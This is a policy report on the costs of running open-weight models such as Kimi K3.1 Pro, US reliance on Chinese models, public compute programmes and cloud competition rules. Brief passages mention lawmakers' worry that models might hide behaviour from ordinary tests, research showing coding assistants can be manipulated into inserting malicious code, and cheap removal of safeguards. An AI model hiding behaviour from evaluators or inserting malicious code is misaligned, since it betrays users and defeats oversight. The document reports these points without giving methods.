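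According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models.

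Users can also change a downloaded model enough to sell it as their own product. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

The original developer can't take back any of these copies, which is the user's main protection. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement defending open release, lists the inability to recall copies as a risk because modified versions are hard to trace.

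The user still depends on others for chips, for the next version of the model and for the terms of the licence. Moonshot's licences, for example, have become stricter. The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required only that very large commercial products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, requires a separate agreement from anyone who sells the model as a cloud service and has revenue above $20 million a year. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold.

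A company can still run K3 for its own work without dealing with Moonshot. But if it buys K3 tokens from an inference provider, its service depends on a contract between that provider and Moonshot, and either party can end the contract or raise the price. Only a company that rents chips and runs the model itself is fully protected from these risks, so the cost of doing that matters a great deal.

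### The cost of running Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it should need the same hardware as K3.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits each, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model divides most of its parameters into 896 groups, called experts, and uses only 16 for each token. It calculates with 104 billion parameters at a time, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may need any of the others, so all of them have to stay in the chips' memory. A customer with few requests pays for enough chips to hold the whole model and leaves most of that hardware idle.

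Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, have 2.3 terabytes in total. Loading Kimi K3 leaves about 0.7 terabytes for keeping track of the requests in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the popular serving program vLLM, lists eight B300s as the minimum, or 16 of the older B200s.

These chips have no single market price because rents vary so much between contracts. The calculation below assumes $5 per chip per hour, which is between the $3.70 that the startup Krea agreed to pay in the spring on a one-year contract and the roughly $9.50 that CoreWeave seems to have earned on its shortest contracts. At $5, eight chips cost $960 a day.

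*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's API prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a customer sends three input tokens for every output token, a million tokens cost $4 on average. Renting therefore becomes cheaper than the API above 240 million tokens a day ($960 divided by $4). A 1,500-token hospital letter and its 500-token summary use 2,000 tokens, so the company would need to summarize 120,000 letters a day to reach that volume.

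| | Rent of $5 per chip-hour | Rent of $2.50 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rent for eight chips | $960 | $480 |
| Break-even, counting only chips | 240 million tokens a day | 120 million |
| The same in hospital letters | 120,000 a day | 60,000 |
| Break-even with one engineer at $200,000 a year | 377 million tokens a day | 257 million |
| Break-even for 64 chips, counting only chips | 1.92 billion tokens a day | 960 million |

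A ten-person company with 5,000 letters a day would pay $40 a day through the API, far less than the rent at either price. Airbnb's 250,000 summaries a day would pass the break-even point if each took 2,000 tokens, for a total of 500 million tokens a day.

The machine also has to be fast enough to process 240 million tokens a day, which is about 350 tokens a second per chip around the clock. vLLM reports more than 2,000 per chip in a much larger installation, probably counting input as well as output. At that speed a million tokens would cost 69 cents, about a sixth of the API price. Eight chips alone would be less efficient because they have little memory left to serve many requests at once. According to Northflank, a cloud platform, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. Demand is also uneven. If all the letters arrive during an eight-hour working day, the machine has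 to run three times as fast in those hours and is idle for the rest of the day.

Coding agents need a separate calculation because API sellers discount cache reads, the text that agents send repeatedly. If 97% of the tokens are cache reads at a tenth of the input price, 2% are new input and 1% are output, the average API price is about 33 cents per million tokens, and the break-even point rises to 2.9 billion tokens a day. Repeated tokens would also take less work on the rented machine, but it would still need to be very busy to break even.

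Halving chip rent halves the break-even volume only if chips are the sole expense and the API price doesn't change. For a user also paying one engineer, the volume falls by about a third, from 377 million to 257 million tokens. If the API price also halves, as it would under full pass-through, the break-even volume rises to 514 million, because the engineer costs as much as before, while the API seller spreads its engineers' pay over all its customers. Cheaper compute can therefore make it harder to save money by running a large model oneself.

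For simple jobs, running K3.1 Pro at any volume costs more than using a small closed model. At November's prices, the small closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cost 20 cents per million tokens at the same mix. K3.1 Pro would cost more than three times as much, even on a fully busy cluster. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, suggests that most teams buy K3-class models through an API and run smaller open models themselves.

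A small open model may fit on one H100, which costs about $24,000 a year to rent at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. Our ten-person company would otherwise spend about $730 a year on small closed models, so it would pay roughly $23,000 more a year to keep patients' letters off a developer's servers and its summariser from changing. If rents halved, the extra cost would fall to about $11,000. Cheaper compute makes that control more affordable in this case, though part of an engineer's time would probably cost more than the chip.

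### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of that control depends on how good the downloaded model is. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at about three months.

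Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer delays in particular skills. In October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the delay was about seven months. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. The company with the hospital letters could probably run a model good enough for its purpose on one rented chip.

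Artificial Analysis has measured smaller gaps. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed the two leading open models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on its index, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 8 points behind. Willison reported that by October K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November, so K3.1 Pro probably ranks lower now.

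Public benchmarks may overstate open models' ability, since developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The private results might exaggerate the gap, because private testers often use outside hosts, which may serve a slightly worse version of the model. Four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability.

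More open models have also become available outside China. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in October. Amazon followed with Ergo in December. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

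The strongest open models are no longer especially cheap to buy. K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol have the same API price. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of an average coding task at $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier data showed open models priced about 90% below closed models of equal ability, but that discount seems to have nearly vanished at the top of the market.

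### American companies and Chinese models

Public data on spending understate how many companies use open models. Ramp's figure of 3.6% probably misses companies that run their own copies, because they pay a cloud provider for chips and pay the developer nothing.

Better evidence comes from an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), whose Republican chairs published the results in November. DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had deployed 25 model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The three companies may not be typical, because the committees chose them for their known or suspected use of Chinese models. The chairs concluded that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap,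 adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

The chairs compare the trend to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that companies may come to rely on models whose developers answer to Beijing, and that copies are hard to trace once they are built into other products. They also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. The report's 12 recommendations include a programme to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

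Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, replied that lawmakers had misunderstood the technology and that Chinese companies had no access to Airbnb's data (Lung, in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). The committees largely agree about the data, accepting that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. They also worry that the models could behave in ways that ordinary tests fail to detect, a concern Chesky's reply does not address. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

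The comparison with Huawei is weaker for control than for security, because a phone network needs its supplier for spare parts and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. A model would also be quicker to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months, whereas rural phone companies needed years to replace their Huawei equipment.

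A ban would also limit users' control, because their own government can restrict a copy that no company can take back. A small American firm with federal contracts would have to use a weaker open model or buy tokens from a closed developer. Ergo may eventually fill the gap, but it came out only eleven days after the chairs' report. *China blows past America on AI*, a summer article in the Washington Examiner, says that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open models, and that most of Silicon Valley opposed them.

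### Who pays for free models

All of this relies on companies that train expensive models and then give away the weights, which makes it hard to recover the cost by selling tokens. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens, more than a third of what OpenRouter would handle in a year at its March 2026 rate. To break even, it has to charge $1 per million tokens on top of the cost of serving them. A rival can download the same weights without spending the $500 million and charge almost $1 less.

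Demirer and colleagues describe this kind of competition among companies that host open models, including some that offer popular models free. BestHub, a developer site, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax tightened its licence after the clouds of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu sold cheap coding plans built on open-weight models. Individuals can still run MiniMax's model for their own coding, and academics can use it for research. Moonshot's rule on resellers serves a similar purpose. These licences help developers pay for the next model, but they reduce the competition between hosts that has kept open models cheap for customers who can't run the models themselves.

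Other companies release models because they earn their money elsewhere. Amazon and Alibaba rent out chips and get paid whichever model their customers run, and Nvidia sells chips to all of them. Cheaper compute would lower these companies' cost of training a model to give away. But if the closed developers spent the savings on larger training runs, as Sutton's theory predicts, a company would have to spend as much as before to keep its free model within four months of theirs.

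Chinese developers also have help from the state. The House committees say that the leading ones lose large sums and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models support China's industrial dominance and that Chinese AI policy gives priority to manufacturing productivity and to models tailored for particular industries. If industrial strength is the aim, the state has a reason to keep supporting free models even if the developers never make a profit.

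But some companies have already stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models but keeps others, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, behind an API. The House committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Switching between Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen protects users if one developer stops releasing weights, but not if the Chinese government restricts all three.

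Security concerns may also persuade developers to release less. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The House committees say that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A hospital or small software company that wanted an open model to look for weaknesses in its own systems would therefore get a less capable one.

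If open-weight releases stopped tomorrow, every existing copy would still work. The hospital-letter company could keep the same summariser for years. But a company that competes on quality would fall behind. If its open model is four months behind the best closed ones today, it would be 16 months behind in a year.

Outsiders could close part of that gap by training the last release further. Moonshot raised its score on long coding tasks from about 56% to 61% by training K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, and Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model it had not trained. Cheaper compute makes this work more affordable, but replacing the original model costs much more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, which came out five months later. A group of outsiders might manage a run the size of K2.5's, but it would probably need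 far more compute to match the closed developers' newest models.

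## Public compute and reserved capacity

Outsiders need chips to continue training an open model, but the rental market offers small customers few chips on terms they can meet. A government can help by giving outsiders free time on machines it owns, subsidizing what they rent from private providers, or supporting the construction of a private data centre that agrees to reserve some capacity for them.

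### The shrinking public share

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which the US government ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) traces this change for Epoch AI across about 500 systems. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the tracked capacity in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Joint projects made up the rest.

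The true public share is probably lower than in the dataset, which covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because governments announce their machines more readily than companies do. If the dataset included half of all public capacity but only an eighth of the rest, the public share in 2025 would be about 4%.

Public capacity still grew during those years. The performance of the leading public systems increased by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company systems. At those rates, performance rises 47-fold over six years for public systems and nearly 390-fold for company systems. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while Colossus cost about $7 billion.

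Who owns compute doesn't fully show who uses it, since universities can rent from a cloud. But most universities can't rent as much compute as leading models now need. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on supercomputers run by universities and national laboratories, along with cloud credits, software and model access donated by companies.

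*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) explains who can use the pilot and how to apply. Projects must involve AI, all participants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, and teams must publish their results openly. Some companies may qualify. Applicants write up to three pages, and reviewers meet about once a month. Successful teams hear within three months and have a year to use their computing time. Teams that need only a short trial can get an answer in two weeks. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes the access as free.

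The pilot started with more compute than it has now. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first machines equalled roughly 5,000 H100s. Summit supplied 87.5% of that, and the government planned to retire it in October 2024. The remaining machines equalled only about 625 H100s. By January 2026, Dahan listed 1,360 H100-class chips at five centres, plus about 900 older A100s and some other hardware. NSF paid for part of the increase, including 208 chips at a centre in Illinois, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*.

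*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, or about 360 a year. If those 360 had the 1,360 chips to themselves all year, which they do not, each would get just under four chips for the year. Renting that much would cost about $90,000 at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. That is a useful grant for a university laboratory, but the median OpenAI researcher uses about that much AI, at list prices, in 38 days.

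Demand for public compute exceeds supply. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, though some of the other requests may still have been awaiting review. Antypas also concluded that researchers needed faster and more interactive access.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the teams' work. One team used more than 134 million captioned images to train a model that identifies crop pests. Another, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. NSF naturally chose successes, but the second project is the kind of research that companies selling coding assistants have less reason to publish.

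NAIRR's future depends on yearly budgets. House and Senate committees proposed $25 million and $30 million respectively for the pilot in 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and its Senate counterpart. At OpenAI's planned rate of compute spending for the year, $30 million would last a little over five hours. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego. The centre will run the programme's website, coordinate suppliers and train users, but the award does not pay for a large new machine.

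In August, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme to fund state and regional hubs. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, put the initial number at ten. An even split would give each hub $10 million, which would buy just under 300 H100s at their launch price and leave nothing for staff or a building. In May, a House committee voted to cut NSF's total 2027 budget by 20%, and the president had asked for a 54% cut, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

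### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC. By late 2025 it had chosen 19 sites as AI Factories, public computing centres with staff who help researchers and young companies use them. Startups and small firms can apply for free computing time for innovation projects. The middle tier of access offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months. The full amount would cost about $137,000 at the October transaction price.

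The largest of the machines, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Public compute also contributed to an early European success. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna, for their resources and help. Mistral also had private money and a commercial cluster, so the public machine helped but was not the reason the company exists.

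The next step is much bigger sites called gigafactories, which the European Commission has described as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest from organisations that wanted to build or host one, but these are little evidence of how many startups want to use them. In July 2026 it opened bidding for up to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan's (2026) *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* notes that only about €1 billion was committed.

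If all seven sites open with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100e, they would hold about 1.75 million H100e, almost exactly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If public bodies then received a third of the computing time, in line with their share of the money, they could allocate more than 580,000 H100e, nearly as much as SpaceXAI was using. No public programme has ever come close to that. But the leading companies will have more compute by the time the sites run. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, and even if it only doubled each year after that, it would reach about 7 million H100e by the end of 2027.

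### Britain, India and California

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200 chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge called Dawn. Researchers apply for time and pay nothing, and some calls are open to small companies. Early projects included adapting Nvidia's open Nemotron models to reason in Welsh, a language with too few speakers to attract much commercial effort. In 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to around 110,000 H100e, about 6% of what OpenAI was using in 2025.

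Under the IndiaAI Mission, India's government signs up private cloud companies through tenders and pays up to 40% of the price when startups, universities, students or public bodies rent chips from them. Officials put the subsidised price at about 65 rupees an hour on average, less than a dollar, and counted about 38,000 chips of various kinds in the scheme by late 2025. In early 2026 they said they would add 20,000 more.

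The government also picked a few companies to build Indian models. The startup Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours if run continuously. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. In early 2026 Sarvam released models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and published their weights. India's scheme has therefore given at least one newcomer enough compute to build a substantial model. A company summarising hospital letters would get the cheap hourly rate but a far smaller allocation than Sarvam's.

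California's effort is less advanced. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for safe and equitable AI research. The law asks the consortium for a plan by January 2027, but only if the legislature provides money.

### What a public machine can train

The table compares each chip count with OpenAI's compute and with the compute used in V3's final training run. It counts each H100 or GH200 as one H100e and uses Epoch AI's median estimate of 1,743,000 H100e for OpenAI. The last column divides the chip-hours of V3's final run by the number of chips to estimate how long those chips would take to complete it.

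| System | H100e | Share of OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 | Time for a run the size of V3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's H100-class chips | 1,360 | 0.08% | 86 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.3% | 21 days |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 1.4% | 5 days |

The NAIRR figure is theoretical because its chips are spread across five centres that no single network joins. The largest group, 608 chips in Texas, would take more than six months to complete the run, and nobody else could use them during that time. A run of this size is feasible on the two European machines. V3 was one of the best open models at the end of 2024, so public compute of this kind can support models that were near the frontier two years ago.

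In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on up to 4,096 chips of the national supercomputer, and published its weights, data and code. Apertus did not match the best models of its day, but it is valuable because anyone can study how it was built and keep using it on their own terms.

A current frontier model is out of reach because its final training run takes far more compute than V3's did, and the experiments before that run take even more. A public centre also has hundreds of other users, so giving Isambard-AI to one team for three weeks would make every other project wait.

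Evaluation and research on existing models need far less compute. Eight recent chips can hold Kimi K3, so even a modest public system can let researchers test it. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric uses NAIRR resources to let scientists inspect and alter the internal workings of very large models. Researchers can do this only with models whose weights are available. Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu in Finland, argues in the opinion paper *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) that open weights without public compute leave scrutiny to whoever owns the chips, while public compute without open weights only shifts control to whoever allocates access.

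Public programmes also tend to support developing a model but not running it in a product. A small company could adapt its summariser for free at a European AI Factory, but it would then have to rent chips commercially to run the model every day. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), recommends a public compute strategy that covers running models as well as developing and adapting them. It notes that people may be unable to use an openly licensed model because they lack the machines or skills.

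### Vouchers and donated credits

A voucher is quicker to set up than a supercomputer, since the chips already exist, and it lets the user choose a provider. Its value depends on the price per chip-hour. Microsoft offered NAIRR researchers $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. At $2.35 an hour, the one-year H100 price in March 2026, the credits would buy 8.5 million chip-hours, or about 970 chips for a year. At $11.06, Google's on-demand list price in July, they would buy about 210 chips for a year. A donor that values its gift at list price can therefore appear much more generous than it is. NSF's agreement with the cloud company Voltage Park avoids this by fixing the quantity at one million H100 hours, or about 114 chips for a year.

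Vouchers can also raise rental prices when chips are scarce. If there are no spare chips and every customer gets a 40% subsidy, customers bid up the full price by 67%. They then pay as much as they did without the subsidy, and all of the subsidy goes to the chips' owners. A scheme that covers a small part of the market avoids most of this increase, because other customers' demand still sets the price. Its recipients gain, partly at the expense of customers without vouchers.

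Vouchers work badly when outsiders need them most, because a provider that has sold out cannot honour them. India's tenders reduce this risk by contracting capacity in advance, but donated credits have no such protection. In January 2026 Dahan listed the contributions from Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's clouds as "on pause". Dahan gave no reason, but rental prices had begun to rise, and a cloud company short of chips has an obvious motive to save them for paying customers.

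### Capacity in exchange for land, permits or money

Governments could ask data-centre developers for compute in return for benefits such as land, grid connections, planning permission and tax relief. Brazil tried a version of this in September 2025 with a provisional measure called Redata, which offered tax relief to data centres that made at least 10% of their capacity available to the domestic market, among other conditions. Provisional measures lapse unless Congress turns them into law. The 10% condition was also loose, because the domestic market includes large banks and the local branches of foreign companies.

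A useful condition would have to specify small customers, and its cost depends on whether it fixes the price or only the terms. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. If the hardware at the site with 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips cost $1.2 billion, an exemption from a 6% tax would save the owner $72 million. If the state asked in return for 10% of the chips at half of a $3.70 hourly market price, the owner would lose about $39 million a year, or nearly $195 million over five years, and would turn the exemption down.

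A condition that covered only the rental terms would be much cheaper. The owner could charge the market price for the 2,400 chips but would have to rent them in blocks of, say, 64, for a year or less, and without requiring a 30% deposit. Short contracts usually earn more per chip-hour than long ones. The cost would come from lenders, who would worry about the 10% of the site that wasn't rented in advance. A government could cover that risk by promising to rent any chips left over, which would cost it nothing in a shortage but could cost a lot in a glut.

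*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which the American government would pay providers to offer training and compute to small businesses and poorly funded organisations. This would avoid relying on local authorities to bargain for startups they may never meet, which is difficult because a town worried about water and electricity bills will probably ask for help with those first.

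Reserving capacity for small firms has gone wrong before. In 1996 the US telecoms regulator set aside a block of radio spectrum for small companies and let them pay in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion, could not pay and went bankrupt, and much of the spectrum lay idle for years while the dispute went through the courts. Compute is less likely to sit idle, because an owner can rent a chip to someone else the day a tenant leaves. But whoever reserves capacity still needs a rule for choosing between applicants and a way to check that they are not fronts for larger firms.

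### Compute held in common

Outsiders can also pool machines themselves. The National Research Platform is a network of computers across American universities, led by centres in California, Nebraska and Massachusetts. According to NJEdge (2026), a central team handles systems, security and user support for universities outside the top research tier. This helps because a small college may have nobody who can run the chips, even if it gets them free. In New York's Empire AI consortium, several universities similarly share a centre in Buffalo funded by the state and private donors.

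The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without private owners or state control. She found that durable commons set clear limits on who may use the resource, match what members take to what they contribute, and let members change the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her principles to AI, including to NAIRR and EuroHPC.

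NAIRR meets the first of these tests and partly meets the second, since users must share their results openly in exchange for access. It falls short on the third. Reviewers recommend projects, and then a committee with a representative from every resource provider matches them to machines. The providers include companies whose products the researchers may be testing. Users will have a forum in the new operations centre, but it will collect their feedback without giving them a vote. Teams that request only government-funded machines can at least ask the programme to hide their proposals from outside partners.

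The designs differ in which kind of access they widen:

| Design | Access to use | Access to build | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Little, unless it also funds daily running | Good for research and mid-sized models | Good if users keep their models, but a committee decides who gets time |
| Vouchers | Good while they last | Good for small projects, poor in a shortage | Weak, as the provider can end the contract |
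| Reserved capacity | Indirect, through the small firms that rent it | Potentially the best for startups | Moderate, if the condition lasts as long as the site |
| Cooperative | Good for members | Limited by what members can pay for | Strongest, as members own the machines |

### Suppliers, delays and national champions

Most of the money still reaches the same suppliers. Isambard-AI and JUPITER run on Nvidia chips, Stan points out that the gigafactories' chips will be American too, and NAIRR's donors include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A public machine does not reduce a country's dependence on chip designers, but it does change who decides how the chips are used. A university with a public allocation does not have to outbid a frontier developer for computing time. Public buyers can also give a smaller designer an early customer. Dawn uses Intel's chips, and NAIRR offers time on hardware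 from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. These purchases are too small to threaten Nvidia, but they let researchers write software for its rivals' chips.

Public procurement is slow. The US government set up NAIRR's task force in 2020, and its operations centre followed six years later. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and opened bidding 17 months later, whereas xAI built the first stage of Colossus in about four months. If chips do 30% more arithmetic per dollar each year, a government that fixes its specification three years before the machine opens gets less than half the performance the same money would buy at opening. It can avoid much of that loss by fixing the budget early and choosing the chips late, or by adding hardware every year, as NSF has done at existing centres.

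Delay also gives governments time to change their minds. In August 2024, Britain's new government dropped an £800 million plan for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then restored £750 million of funding in June 2025. A startup can't plan around such reversals, and a research group would find it hard. Multi-year contracts with private providers would be steadier, but users would again depend on a few large firms, which public ownership would avoid.

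Lovén warns that publicly backed national AI systems have tended to end up controlled by favoured domestic suppliers. The EU's gigafactory rules give some grounds for that worry. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by a European think tank, quotes the tender as calling for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion, and a consortium that has to repay investors on that scale will want customers with long contracts and good credit, as a neocloud does. Open Future describes the public money as guaranteed demand, which would make the state one more anchor tenant.

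A state that is an anchor tenant can do a lot for outsiders if it gives its compute time away. It could split its hours into small allocations for startups and universities, publish who received them, and bar the site's owners and their partners from applying. It could also require open weights from any large model trained on those hours, so that others benefit too. Sarvam published its weights, and the Swiss universities published everything. A national champion that trained a closed model on public chips would give its government a domestic supplier, but the country's small companies would be buying tokens from another firm that can raise its prices.

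## Competition law and rules on access

Public programmes reach a small part of the world's compute. Private companies own most of the rest, but governments can change what those companies may do with it. Competition law has traditionally worked case by case, with an authority blocking a merger or proving in court that a dominant firm has abused its position, which can take years. Newer laws, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, set duties in advance for firms that an authority has named as especially powerful. The EU's Data Act goes further and applies to most cloud providers, large or small.

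### Switching between clouds

Less than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) put Microsoft's and AWS's shares of basic cloud infrastructure at 30–40% each, and found that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. It attributed this partly to egress fees and technical differences between clouds. The CMA cleared committed-spend discounts because rivals can profitably compete against them.

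The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, addresses these barriers. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a law firm's annotated copy, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. The provider then has 30 days to help with the move while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge only what the switch costs it. After that, it may not charge for switching, including for data egress, as the European Commission's *Data Act explained* confirms.

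For many customers the ban removes only a small part of the cost of leaving. A company with 500 terabytes in one cloud and $2 million still owed on a commitment would save about $40,000 in egress fees. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that providers can still enforce early termination penalties. If the penalty equals the whole remaining commitment, the ban removes about 2% of the bill. The company may also have to pay both providers during the move.

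A company that keeps its data in one cloud and rents chips in another gets less help, since providers can still charge customers who use two clouds at once for the actual cost of moving data out. This may not matter much for heavy AI work. If the second cloud's chips were each $3 an hour cheaper, a company renting 64 of them would recover the $80,000 cost of copying a petabyte in about 17 days. A company that moved a petabyte every week for a few hours of computing would never recover the cost.

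Enforcement of the Data Act is at an early stage. In October 2026 the Dutch regulator ACM published a draft guide with a 28-question checklist for cloud contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The Commission has also proposed amending the act as part of a package meant to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

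Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, took a softer approach in March 2026, when its board accepted voluntary steps from Microsoft and AWS. The CMA's inquiry had recommended that the board consider giving the two companies "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to impose binding rules on them. *Actions on cloud and business software* (CMA, 2026) lists the voluntary steps. Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

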